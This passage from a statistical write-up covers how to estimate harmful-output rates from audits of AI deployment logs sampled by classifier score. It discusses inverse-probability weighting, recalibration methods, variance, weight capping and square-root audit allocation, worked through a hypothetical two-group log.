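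Deshpande and Kuleshov also show that calibration limits extreme weights. If every true audit probability is above some value $\delta$, every calibrated estimate is too, because a calibrated estimate equals the average true probability of the transcripts that share it. In the two-group log, no perfectly calibrated model could produce a weight above 5,000. The guarantee is weaker in practice because the analyst does not know $\delta$ if nobody recorded the selection, and recalibration on a finite log is only approximate.

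Third, recalibration with enough data lowers an upper bound on the estimate's error. The error itself can still rise when the bound falls, so experiments are needed to tell whether recalibration usually reduces it.

### Which models gain

For a more realistic test, Gutman and colleagues used data from a 2016 causal inference competition, which combined 58 characteristics of 4,802 real people with simulated treatments and outcomes. They estimated the treatment probabilities with ordinary logistic regression, two penalized versions (lasso and ridge), random forests and boosted trees. Platt scaling consistently reduced the error in the estimated effect. The two tree-based models improved most, and sometimes became more accurate than the logistic models. The logistic models had less room to improve because they were better calibrated to begin with. On the team's simpler simulated data, where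 logistic regression had the correct formula, logistic regression's gains were small and inconsistent.

The published version of the study reports that larger improvements in calibration went with larger improvements in the estimated effect. Better *covariate balance* did not explain the gains. Researchers often judge weights by this balance, which is how similar the average characteristics of the treated and untreated groups are after weighting. Gutman and colleagues found that recalibration sometimes reduced and sometimes increased the largest remaining difference in any one characteristic, but the error in the estimated effect fell in both cases.

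The conditions were fairly favourable. All five datasets came from one simulated process, which the team chose for its simple outcomes and decent overlap. They also picked Platt scaling because it suited how they had generated the data.

Deshpande and Kuleshov found the largest gain from recalibration in simulated genetic data, where they estimated the effects of 1,000 genetic variants on a trait. One of their models was naive Bayes, which treats every feature as independent evidence. Related people share many variants, so the model repeatedly counts much the same evidence and becomes extremely overconfident. Recalibration cut its error from 1,456 to 18.2. For logistic regression, the error fell only from 27.9 to 23.6.

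They also reported gains for logistic regression in a simulated drug study after recalibrating with isotonic regression. Under four rules for who received the drug, the error fell from 0.348 to 0.107, from 0.211 to 0.195, from 0.164 to 0.148 and from 0.075 to 0.048. This seems to conflict with the small gains that Gutman and colleagues found for the same type of model. Klaassen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the simulation assigned the drug. Under one rule, for example, patients received it exactly when they were over 50 and their disease severity was above 0.7. The true probabilities were therefore all 0 or 1, which logistic regression fits badly. When Klaassen and colleagues adapted the simulation to make assignment partly random, recalibration reduced the error of the weighted estimate only from 0.12 to 0.11.

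A fixed rule like this is equivalent to staff reading every transcript above a threshold and none below it. Recalibration cannot correct for that kind of selection, so the drug study is weak evidence about audits.

### Platt scaling against isotonic regression

van der Laan and colleagues compared the two methods on data from a 2017 competition, with 250 simulated datasets of 4,302 people for each of eight settings. They estimated treatment probabilities with boosted trees. Their estimates were *doubly robust*, which means that they combined the weights with predictions of the outcome and needed only one of the two models to be right.

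The table gives results for the four settings in which some people were almost certain to receive the treatment or almost certain not to. The error is the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect, and should be 95%.

| Setting | Error: no recalibration | Error: Platt | Error: isotonic | Coverage: none | Coverage: Platt | Coverage: isotonic |
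|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.072 | 25% | 68% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 56% | 87% | 92% |
| 22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 18% | 32% | 79% |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 53% | 84% | 92% |

Both methods improved on plain inversion in every setting. In settings 20 and 24, Platt scaling had the lower error but isotonic regression had the better coverage. The squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. In setting 20, Platt scaling had more bias (0.087, compared with 0.035 for isotonic regression), but its estimates had a smaller standard deviation (0.11, compared with 0.17). Confidence intervals allow for random variation but not for bias, so the isotonic intervals were wider and contained the true rate more often. A developer that publishes a rate with an interval would probably prefer isotonic regression.

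In the other four settings, where everyone had a reasonable chance of either treatment, recalibration made almost no difference. In setting 17, for example, the error was 0.013 with Platt scaling, with isotonic regression and with no recalibration.

Ballinari and Bearth reached the opposite conclusion about isotonic regression. They also used doubly robust estimates, and simulated 1,000 samples of 2,000 people in each of six settings. In the hardest setting, the chance of treatment ranged from 5% to 95% and depended on people's characteristics in a complicated way. The errors in that setting were as follows:

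| Recalibration | Random forest | Boosted trees | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 0.199 | 0.159 |
| Platt scaling | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.285 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.859 | 0.386 | 1.515 |

For boosted trees, Platt scaling also raised the coverage of the intervals from 7.5% to 92.7%. But it made the lasso estimates much worse, although the paper's summary states that every method except isotonic regression at least halved the error in this setting. Venn–Abers calibration was the only one of the three methods that worked with all the models. In the two easiest settings, Platt scaling and Venn–Abers neither helped nor hurt, while isotonic regression raised the error from about 0.05 to more than 1.2.

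The two studies disagree about isotonic regression largely because van der Laan and colleagues fitted it to the full sample, while Ballinari and Bearth fitted it to small, separate parts of the data. Klaassen and colleagues compared both approaches directly, and their results support this explanation. In the simulation adapted from the drug study, a doubly robust estimate based on logistic regression had an error of 0.11 without recalibration. Isotonic regression on the full sample left the error at 0.11, but the nested scheme, which sets aside separate data for recalibration, raised it to 0.23. Isotonic regression is therefore a reasonable choice for audit probabilities if the analyst fits it to the whole log.

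### Results for plain weighting

In doubly robust estimates, the outcome model can make up for some of the error that bad weights cause. The plain weighted estimates of Klaassen and colleagues are closer to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Klaassen and colleagues tested four simulated populations, with 2,000 people in each of the first three and 4,000 in the last. The table gives the error without recalibration, after clipping probabilities to between 1% and 99%, and after isotonic regression on the full sample.

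| Population | Model for the treatment | No repair | Clipped | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy treatment choice | Boosted trees | 1.77 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Limited overlap | Boosted trees | 2.98 | 2.74 | 0.20 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Nonlinear relations | Boosted trees | 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.43 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
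| One in ten treated | Boosted trees | 8.45 | 6.17 | 0.11 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Recalibration greatly improves the estimates from boosted trees, much more than clipping does. Clipping changes only the most extreme probabilities, while recalibration also corrects the others. Without either correction, random forests gave even worse estimates than boosted trees. When one in ten people received the treatment, the random forests' error was in the hundreds of millions, because some treated people had estimated treatment probabilities of almost zero. Isotonic regression reduced that error to 0.12.

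Part of the gain is due to a poor starting point. Klaassen and colleagues ran every model with default settings, whereas Gutman and colleagues chose settings that gave good Brier scores. An analyst who tunes the audit model carefully should expect a smaller improvement.

The table also shows that a good model is still needed after recalibration. In the population with nonlinear relations, recalibrated boosted trees had an error of 0.43, five times that of logistic regression without recalibration. Almost all of this error was bias, since the estimates varied by only 0.07 across simulated datasets.

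### Perfectly calibrated and useless

Suppose an analyst gives every transcript in the two-group log the same audit probability, the overall audit rate of 1,098 in a million. The weighted estimate is then the raw share of 24.6% instead of 0.35%. Yet this constant is perfectly calibrated, because it equals the share of transcripts that were audited. Its expected calibration error and chi-squared error are both zero, and the weights add up to a million. Deshpande and Kuleshov use the same kind of constant to show that calibration is not sufficient.

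The formula for the average error shows what is missing. Let $g$ be a group of $N_g$ transcripts that share the same estimate. If the model is calibrated, that estimate equals the group's average true audit probability $\bar{\pi}_g$, and the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\theta}_{HT}\big]-\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_g N_g\,\frac{\text{Cov}_g(y,\pi)}{\bar{\pi}_g},$$

where $\text{Cov}_g(y,\pi)$ is the covariance between harm and the true audit probability within the group. With a constant estimate, the whole log is one group. Staff audited the more dangerous transcripts far more often, so the covariance is positive, at about 0.000266. Dividing by 0.001098 gives an error of 24.25 percentage points, which is the difference between 24.6% and 0.35%.

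Deshpande and Kuleshov give a condition that, together with calibration, is sufficient. The model must give different estimates to any two transcripts with different true audit probabilities. They call this *separability* and acknowledge that it is a strong condition in practice. The covariance formula shows that a weaker condition is enough. The model may give the same estimate to transcripts with different audit probabilities, provided that audit probability is uncorrelated with harmfulness among the transcripts that share an estimate.

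In a less extreme case than the constant, suppose half of the 10,000 transcripts in group B are about medicine. Of these, 50% are harmful, compared with 10% of the others. Staff are especially interested in medicine, so they audit 15% of the medical transcripts but only 3% of the others. Group B still has a harm rate of 30% and an audit rate of 9%. If a model uses only the safety classifier's score, it estimates an audit probability of 0.09 for every transcript in the group. This estimate is perfectly calibrated, so recalibration doesn't change it. But staff find an average of 390 harmful transcripts in the group instead of 270, and the estimated harm rate for the log is 0.48%.

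The analyst can fix this by giving the audit model the topic of each transcript. Its estimates then become 0.15 and 0.03, and the average estimate returns to 0.35%. No function of the score alone could make this correction, because the score is the same for both kinds of transcript.

A balance check reveals the problem: at a weight of 11.1 each, the 750 audited medical transcripts represent 8,333 transcripts, but the log contains only 5,000 medical transcripts in group B. In simulations by Gutman and colleagues, balance was a poor predictor of how much recalibration helped, but it can show that the audit model has overlooked a logged feature. Neither balance checks nor calibration can detect selection based on unlogged features.

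### How far the results carry over to deployment logs

None of the five studies uses content-moderation or deployment logs, and audits differ from these studies in two important ways.

Audits are much rarer than the treatments in these studies. In the two-group log, staff audit about one transcript in 900. The closest case is a real dataset that Ballinari and Bearth used, covering 80,706 unemployed people in Switzerland, of whom 2,412 (3%) attended a language course. They estimated the course's effect on months in work over the following half-year. On the full data, the estimate without recalibration was a loss of 0.594 months. On a random eighth of the data, with about 300 attendees, the estimated loss was 0.730 months without recalibration and 0.614 with Platt scaling. On half the data, the two estimates were closer, at 0.650 and 0.628. The true effect is unknown, so the full-data estimate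 is only a benchmark. Still, the result suggests that recalibration helps most when there are few selected cases, as there often are in an audit.

Harm is also rare, whereas most outcomes in these studies were quantities that vary from person to person, such as recovery time. In the two-group log, about nine audits in ten find no harmful transcript in group A. Correcting group A's weight does not change the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from those audits, but the weight has a large effect on the estimate in the remaining tenth of audits. Recalibration therefore improves the average over many audits more reliably than it improves any single estimate.

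A developer can test the method on its own logs if it has at least one past audit with recorded probabilities. It sets those probabilities aside, estimates them from the audit record and the logged features, and recalibrates the estimates. Comparing the recalibrated probabilities with the recorded ones shows how far off the weights are, and this requires no harm labels. Comparing the harmful-output rates estimated from each set then shows how much the remaining errors affect the result. The test is easier than the real task because a computer drew the original sample using logged information, whereas staff who choose transcripts by hand may respond to things that are not in the log.

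## How extreme weights inflate the variance

With correct audit probabilities, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is right on average over all the audits the plan could have produced. But a developer usually runs only one of those audits, and its estimate can be far from the true rate if a few transcripts have very large weights. In the two-group log, each audited transcript from group A represents 5,000 transcripts, so a single harmful one adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated rate, which is more than the true rate of 0.3495%.

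### The variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The variance of an estimate is its average squared distance from its mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which gives a typical distance. If the developer flips a separate coin for each transcript, the only random quantities in the estimator are the audit indicators $a_i$, each with variance $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$. The variances of independent terms add up, and a constant factor enters squared, so

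$$\text{Var}\big(\hat{\theta}_{HT}\big)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i^2\,\frac{\pi_i(1-\pi_i)}{\pi_i^2}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i\,\text{harmful}}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right).$$

Harmless transcripts add nothing to the sum, and each harmful one adds its inverse weight minus one. The two-group log gives these figures:

| | Group A | Group B | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 495 | 3,000 | 3,495 |
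| Inverse weight minus one | 4,999 | 10.1 | |
| Contribution to the sum | 2,474,505 | 30,333 | 2,504,838 |
| Share of the variance | 98.8% | 1.2% | 100% |

The standard deviation is √2,504,838 / 1,000,000 = 0.00158, or 0.158 percentage points, which is almost half the true rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 495 harmful transcripts with low scores. If group A had contained no harmful transcripts, the standard deviation would have been 0.017 percentage points.

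The estimate from a uniform audit of the same expected size has a standard deviation of 0.178 points. The score-based audit finds about seventy times as many harmful transcripts, but its estimate is only slightly more precise. It measures group B very well, but to do so it audits only 198 transcripts in group A, where a uniform audit would cover 1,087.

### A narrow interval around the wrong rate

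The developer cannot compute this variance exactly, because the sum includes harmful transcripts that nobody audited. The usual estimate of it uses the audited ones:

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}\big(\hat{\theta}_{HT}\big)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,y_i\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i^2}.$$

A standard 95% interval then extends 1.96 estimated standard deviations on either side of the estimated rate. On average, the audit finds only 0.099 of the 495 harmful transcripts in group A, so most audits find none:

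| Harmful transcripts found in group A | Share of audits | Typical estimate | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 0.30% | 0.27% to 0.33% |
| One | 9.0% | 0.80% | −0.18% to 1.78% |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 1.30% or higher | −0.09% to 2.69% or wider |

In about 91% of audits, the estimate is close to 0.30% and the interval is misleadingly narrow. Only about a fifth of these intervals contain the true rate of 0.3495%, and they do so when group B happens to yield more harmful transcripts than usual. Across all audits, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 27% of the time.

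The variance estimate is unbiased, but it is about 80 times too small in audits with no harmful transcript from group A and at least ten times too large in the rest. The lowest estimated rates therefore come with the narrowest intervals. A developer who combines several audits and gives more weight to those with smaller estimated variances will get a rate near 0.30%, because this weighting almost ignores the audits that found harm in group A.

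The usual interval assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. Skalnes and Oberst prove that this holds in the limit of a very large log, provided every audit probability stays above a fixed minimum as the log grows. The audit would then find more and more harmful transcripts in every group that has any, but the expected number of finds here is only 0.099, which is far from that limit.

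The jumps also make trends hard to read. Suppose the developer repeats the audit every month on a new log with the same harm rates. In about 70% of years, at least one monthly estimate will jump from about 0.3% to 0.8% or more. Pooling the twelve audits reduces the standard deviation to 0.046 points, but the developer then has to wait a year and assume that the rate was stable. Even then, in about 30% of years the pooled audits will contain no harmful transcript from group A.

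### Basu's elephants

The classic warning about such weights comes from Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Three years earlier, an elephant called Sambo was of average weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this selection is not random. They compromise on a draw that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

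The draw picks Sambo, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total weight is 100/99 times Sambo's weight. If the draw had picked the big elephant Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, Jumbo 6 and the whole herd 200. The estimated total is 4.04 tonnes if Sambo is drawn and 29,400 tonnes if Jumbo is drawn. The average over all possible draws is 200 tonnes, so the estimator is unbiased, but *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out that the estimate is far from the true total "in every possible sample".

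The two-group log has a milder form of the same problem. Most audits underestimate the true rate by about a seventh, and most of the others give an estimate more than twice the true rate. Only about 4% come within 0.02 percentage points of the true rate.

### Bounding each group separately

A developer can get a more realistic interval by considering each group separately. Even with no harm found in its 198 audits, group A could have a harm rate of up to about 1.5%, because at that rate the chance of finding none is $(1-0.015)^{198}$, or 5%. Group A makes up 99% of the log, so it could contribute almost 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate. Adding 0.30 points for group B gives an upper limit of about 1.8%, compared with 0.33% from the standard interval.

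The 1.8% figure depends on treating group B's rate as known. To account for uncertainty in both groups' rates at once, the developer can split the 5% chance of error between them, which gives an interval from 0.27% to about 2.2%. The interval is wide because 198 audits provide little information about 990,000 transcripts.

The method also works when the audit finds harm in group A. If one of the 198 transcripts is harmful, an exact binomial interval for the group's rate runs from about 0.013% to 2.8%. This interval contains the true rate of 0.05% and, unlike the standard interval, doesn't extend below zero.

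These bounds become very loose if the developer uses many groups. Suppose group A were divided into ten equal bands, with about 20 audits in each and no harm found. Each band's upper limit would be about 14%, so the upper limit on the overall rate would also be about 14%. The developer should therefore use a few broad groups and choose them before seeing the audit labels.

The binomial calculation also requires every transcript in a group to have the same audit probability. If the probability rises smoothly with the score, no broad group meets this condition. Rounding the scores to a few levels before the draw solves the problem.

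### What the effective sample size leaves out

Many analysts summarize the cost of uneven weights with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted audits that would give about the same precision. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed the standard formula, which uses only the inverse weights $w_i$ of the audited transcripts:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

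The effective sample size equals the number of audits when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dwarfs the others. In a typical audit of the two-group log, staff audit 1,098 transcripts. The weights add up to 1,000,000 and their squares to about 4.95 billion, so the effective sample size is 202.

The formula contains no audit labels, so it gives 202 wherever the harm is. The actual precision depends heavily on this. The table keeps the audit plan and the total of 3,495 harmful transcripts fixed and changes only where they are:

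| Where the harmful transcripts are | Standard deviation, percentage points | Uniform audits needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| All in group B | 0.019 | 90,000 |
| 3,000 in group B, 495 in group A | 0.158 | about 1,390 |
| Equally common in both groups | 0.416 | 202 |

Kish's formula is accurate in the last row, where harm is unrelated to the weights. A safety classifier is useful only if its scores are related to harm, so the formula usually understates the precision of a score-based audit. In the actual log, the audit is as precise as a uniform sample of about 1,390 outputs, seven times the size given by the formula.

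Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace this problem to the approximations behind the formula. The formula gives a weighted sample the same figure whatever quantity is being estimated, even though the sample may be very good for estimating one quantity and very bad for another. The figure also never exceeds the number of items in the sample, so it cannot show that a good sampling plan did better than a uniform one, and it never falls below 1, even when the variance is infinite.

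In simulations at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that a larger effective sample size did not always mean a narrower confidence interval. When they simulated a deteriorating risk score, the interval widened by 63% even though the effective sample size rose from 43% to 49% of the labels. In another simulation, they raised the score to a power to concentrate the sample on riskier items. Going from the first power to the second reduced the effective sample size from 43% to 8% of the labels, yet the interval narrowed by about 15%. At the fourth power, a few extreme weights dominated every estimate. The effective sample size was about 1% of the labels, and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at the first power, although 20% of the sampled items violated the policy.

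Their dashboards therefore show the number of violating items next to the effective sample size. In the two-group log, even that number would look adequate, because a typical audit finds 270 harmful transcripts. The developer has to count them separately for each range of weights to see that all 270 have a weight of 11.1 and none has a weight of 5,000.

The effective sample size also does not measure bias. Giving every audited transcript the same weight would produce an effective sample size of 1,098 but a biased estimate of 24.6%.

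### Dividing by the total weight

The Hájek estimator often reduces the effect of a large weight, because that weight appears in both its numerator and its denominator. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives an example with ten units, each with value 1. The first unit has a selection probability of 0.00001, and the others each have a probability of 0.5. If the sample contains only four of the others, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average is 0.8. If it also contains the first unit, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate equals the true average, 1, in both cases.

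Dividing by the sum of the weights would also have prevented the circus statistician's extreme estimates. With one elephant in the sample, the selection probability cancels, so the estimated total is 50 times that elephant's weight, which is 200 tonnes for Sambo and 300 for Jumbo.

In the two-group log, it does not help. Its approximate variance is

$$\text{Var}\big(\hat{\theta}_{H}\big)\approx\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\theta)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right),$$

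which gives a standard deviation of 0.160 points, slightly more than the 0.158 of Horvitz–Thompson. An audit of group A adds about 198 weights of 5,000 to the denominator whether or not one of the transcripts is harmful. One harmful transcript therefore adds 5,000 to the numerator but hardly changes the denominator, and the estimate still jumps by about 0.5 points.

*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) likewise notes that the Hájek estimator usually, but not always, has the smaller variance. Khan and Ugander explain that it has the advantage when units with high values tend to have low selection probabilities. A score-based audit reverses this pattern by giving harmful transcripts higher audit probabilities.

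They also propose an estimator that divides by a mixture of the log's size and the total weight, in proportions chosen from the data. In very large samples, its variance is never higher than that of either standard estimator. For this log, the best mixture puts about 14% on the total weight, but its variance is only 0.05% lower than that of Horvitz–Thompson.

Very uneven weights can also make the Hájek estimator's bias large enough to matter. Miratrix and colleagues warn that the bias can be large if rarely sampled units also tend to have unusually high values. In the Pinterest simulation, a ratio estimator of the same type was off by less than 1% on average at moderate powers of the score, but by 7.5% at the fourth power.

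### Fixing the number of audits

Some of the variance comes from the random number of audits, which the developer can eliminate by fixing the total in advance. Skalnes and Oberst give a formula for the saving. In our notation, the variance falls by approximately

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\,\frac{\left(\sum_i y_i(1-\pi_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)}.$$

In one of their simulations with equal selection probabilities, fixing the sample size reduced the typical error by 26%. In the two-group log, it lowers the variance by only 0.4%, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from which group A transcripts staff audit rather than how many transcripts they audit in total.

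*Stratification* also fixes the number sampled from each group, here 198 from A and 900 from B. This cuts group B's contribution to the variance by 30% but group A's by less than 0.1%, so the standard deviation stays at 0.158 points.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine stratification with score-based sampling. They divide the data into strata, give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and favour items with suspicious scores within each stratum. They report relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of a uniform sample divided by that of the method. On credit-default data with 500 labels, the relative efficiency was 1.42 for the combination, 1.11 for stratification alone and 1.02 for score-based sampling alone.

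The combination does worse than score-based sampling alone when that sampling already allocates labels well across strata. On images of handwritten digits with 80 labels, score-based sampling alone had a relative efficiency of 3.44, and the combination had 2.20. In the two-group log, dividing 1,098 audits in proportion to size would give group B 11 audits. The standard deviation would be 0.154 points, almost the same as before, but most of the variance would come from group B.

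### The bootstrap and its blind spot

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the audited transcripts, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these estimates gives the 95% confidence interval. Dobi and colleagues use the bootstrap because it works better than the standard formula when the weights are heavy-tailed.

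The bootstrap resamples only transcripts that are already in the audit. If staff found no harmful transcript in group A, no resample can contain one from that group, and the bootstrap interval is again about 0.27% to 0.33%. Running more resamples doesn't change this.

If staff found one such transcript, the bootstrap is more informative. About 37% of resamples leave that transcript out, another 37% include it once, and the rest include it at least twice. The resampled estimates cluster around 0.3%, 0.8%, 1.3% and so on, with a 95% interval of about 0.28% to 1.8%. This interval contains the true rate, but the bootstrap can produce it in only about 9% of audits.

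Dobi and colleagues also check how strongly each sampled item influences the estimate and flag days when a few heavily weighted items dominate. In an audit with an estimate of 0.80%, such a check shows that more than 60% of the total comes from one transcript, so its label is worth reviewing again. When the estimate is 0.30%, the check shows nothing unusual because the influential transcripts were not audited.

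### Capping the weights

*Truncation* replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap itself. *Trimming* sets extreme weights to zero. Both reduce the variance but bias the estimate. The table shows their effect on the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the two-group log. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

| Treatment of group A's weights | Average estimate | Standard deviation, points | Total error, points |
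|---|---|---|---|
| Left at 5,000 | 0.350% | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Capped at 2,000 | 0.320% | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Capped at 500 | 0.305% | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| Set to zero | 0.300% | 0.017 | 0.052 |

Capping the weights at 500 reduces the total error by two thirds, and is close to the best possible cap by this measure. But each harmful transcript found in group A then counts as 500 instead of 5,000, so the estimate leaves out nine tenths of the harm that the classifier misses. It is hardly better than an estimate that ignores group A and needs 198 fewer audits.

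In the 91% of audits that find no harm in group A, the cap changes nothing, because no harmful transcript has a weight above 11.1. The estimate is still about 0.30% and the standard interval is still too narrow. All the improvement comes from the other 9%, in which staff find harm that the classifier missed and the cap reduces its weight.

Capping is especially risky when comparing releases. Suppose a new version of the deployed model produces ten times as much harmful output in group A, and the classifier still gives those outputs low scores. The true rate rises from 0.35% to 0.80%, but the average capped estimate rises only from 0.305% to 0.350%.

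Capping is even worse with the Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights. With a cap of 500, the audited transcripts from group A have a total weight of only 99,000, although the group contains 990,000 transcripts. The capped weights add up to 109,000 instead of a million, and the estimate averages about 2.8%, eight times the true rate. If the weights are capped, the analyst should therefore divide by the size of the log.

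The best cap depends on how much harm there is in group A, which the developer doesn't know. van der Laan and colleagues mention methods that choose the cap from the data, but here most audits contain no harmful transcript from group A to learn from. If the developer reports a capped estimate, it should also publish the uncapped one and state the cap. A cap chosen after seeing the estimate is particularly hard to trust, because an analyst is more likely to look for one when the estimate seems too high.

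### Which extreme weights recalibration removes

Recalibration removes extreme weights caused by errors in the estimated audit probabilities. The overconfident model described earlier, for example, gave each audited transcript in group A a weight of 25 million instead of 5,000. Correcting such weights removes both the bias and the enormous variance they cause.

The weight of 5,000 is correct because staff audited one in 5,000 transcripts in group A, so recalibration does not reduce it. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that well-calibrated weights are large only where the true selection probability is small on average. A recalibration method could reduce the weight only by merging group A with transcripts that staff audited more often, which would bias the estimate if harm is also more common among those transcripts.

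Recalibration can also create extreme weights by chance if it uses very small steps. A step with 20,000 transcripts from group A contains four audited ones on average, but about 7% of such steps contain exactly one, and that transcript gets a weight of 20,000. This is another reason for the large minimum step size suggested earlier.

When the sampling design produces a weight as extreme as 5,000, the only way to reduce it is to give low-scoring transcripts a higher audit probability in a later draw.

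## Choosing audit probabilities from calibrated scores

How much to raise the audit probability of low-scoring transcripts depends on how much harm they contain, which recalibrated scores can be used to estimate. Using these scores to plan the next draw can reduce the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Its bias does not depend on the quality of the scores, because the estimate is unbiased as long as every transcript has a nonzero audit probability and those probabilities are recorded.

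### The square-root rule

The variance formula adds up $1/\pi_i-1$ over the harmful transcripts. Before the draw, the developer does not know which transcripts are harmful, but transcript $i$ is harmful with probability $h_i$, so the expected variance is

$$V=\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_i\frac{h_i}{\pi_i}-\sum_i h_i\right).$$

The audit plan affects only the first sum. If the plan has $n$ audits on average, the audit probabilities add up to $n$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

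$$n\sum_i\frac{h_i}{\pi_i}=\left(\sum_i\pi_i\right)\left(\sum_i\frac{h_i}{\pi_i}\right)\ge\left(\sum_i\sqrt{h_i}\right)^2,$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{h_i}$. The best plan is therefore

$$\pi_i=n\,\frac{\sqrt{h_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{h_j}}.$$

If this exceeds 1 for some transcripts, staff audit all of those and apply the rule to the others with the remaining budget.

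Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, prove the same rule, assuming calibrated scores, for a system that searches large datasets with a model that is quick to run and a few labels that are harder to obtain. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, derive a more general rule for estimators that also use a model's predictions. Under this rule, the best sampling probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared prediction error. If the prediction is zero for every transcript, this expected squared error is $h_i$ and the two rules agree.

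In the two-group log, a transcript in group B is 600 times as likely to be harmful as one in group A, so staff should audit it $\sqrt{600}$, or about 24.5, times as often. Proportional sampling, which would audit it 600 times as often, would be best only if staff could tell from the scores which transcripts were harmful. Kang and colleagues call proportional sampling "overconfident" because a score gives only a probability.

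### Four plans for 1,098 audits

The table compares four ways to spend the same budget on the two-group log.

| Audit probability | Audits in A | Audits in B | Weight in A | Weight in B | Harmful transcripts found | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,087 | 11 | 911 | 911 | 4 | 0.178 |
| Proportional to calibrated score | 156 | 942 | 6,366 | 10.6 | 283 | 0.178 |
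| Proportional to raw score | 198 | 900 | 5,000 | 11.1 | 270 | 0.158 |
| Proportional to square root of calibrated score | 880 | 218 | 1,125 | 45.9 | 66 | 0.083 |

The first two plans have the same standard deviation, and this is no accident. Let $H=\sum_j h_j$ be the expected number of harmful transcripts. The first sum in the variance is

$$\text{uniform, } \pi_i=\frac{n}{N}:\qquad \sum_i h_i\,\frac{N}{n}=\frac{NH}{n},$$

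$$\text{proportional, } \pi_i=\frac{n h_i}{H}:\qquad \sum_i h_i\,\frac{H}{n h_i}=\frac{NH}{n}.$$

The two plans are therefore equally precise for any log, as long as every harm probability is positive and no audit probability exceeds 1. Under proportional sampling, each transcript contributes the same amount, $H/n$, to the sum, however low its harm probability, so Group A, which makes up 99% of the log, also makes up 99% of the sum. If some transcripts had a harm probability of exactly zero, proportional sampling would skip them and gain precision, but a developer can rarely be sure that a transcript's harm probability is exactly zero.

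The raw score does better than the calibrated one here by luck. Its errors reduce the ratio between the groups from 600 to 450, which is slightly closer to the ideal 24.5.

The square-root plan is as precise as a uniform audit of about 5,000 transcripts. It finds fewer than a quarter as many harmful transcripts as the proportional plan, but its estimate has less than half the standard deviation. Choosing the plan that finds more harmful transcripts would therefore give a less precise estimate.

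Even with the square-root plan, about 64% of audits find no harmful transcript in group A, and their estimates are still close to 0.30%. But a harmful transcript from group A now raises the estimate by 0.11 percentage points instead of 0.5. An audit that finds none also gives a tighter upper limit on the overall rate. With 880 harmless labels from group A and group B's rate treated as known, that limit is about 0.64%, compared with 1.8% under the raw-score plan.

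Kang and colleagues tested exponents between 0 and 1 on a million synthetic records with calibrated scores. Exponents of 0 (uniform) and 1 (proportional) both did poorly, and 0.5 was close to the best. They wanted to choose a score threshold that captured a given share of the matching records, so the best exponent for estimating a rate could differ slightly.

### When miscalibration costs precision

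If the developer plans the audit with estimates $\hat{h}_i$ instead of the true harm probabilities, the first sum becomes

$$\sum_i\frac{h_i}{\pi_i}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i\sqrt{\hat{h}_i}\right)\left(\sum_i\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\hat{h}_i}}\right).$$

Multiplying every $\hat{h}_i$ by the same factor changes nothing, so only relative errors matter. The raw scores in the two-group log are four times too high in A and three times too high in B, but taking square roots leaves the audit probabilities off by only about 15% relative to each other. The standard deviation is again 0.083 points, and in this log taking the square root affects it far more than recalibrating does.

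Recalibration matters much more if the classifier is overconfident. Suppose its log-odds are twice their correct values, so it scores the groups 0.00000025 and 0.155. The square-root rule then assigns only 123 audits to group A, and the standard deviation is 0.201 points, higher than for a uniform sample. Recalibrating the scores first brings the standard deviation back to 0.083 points.

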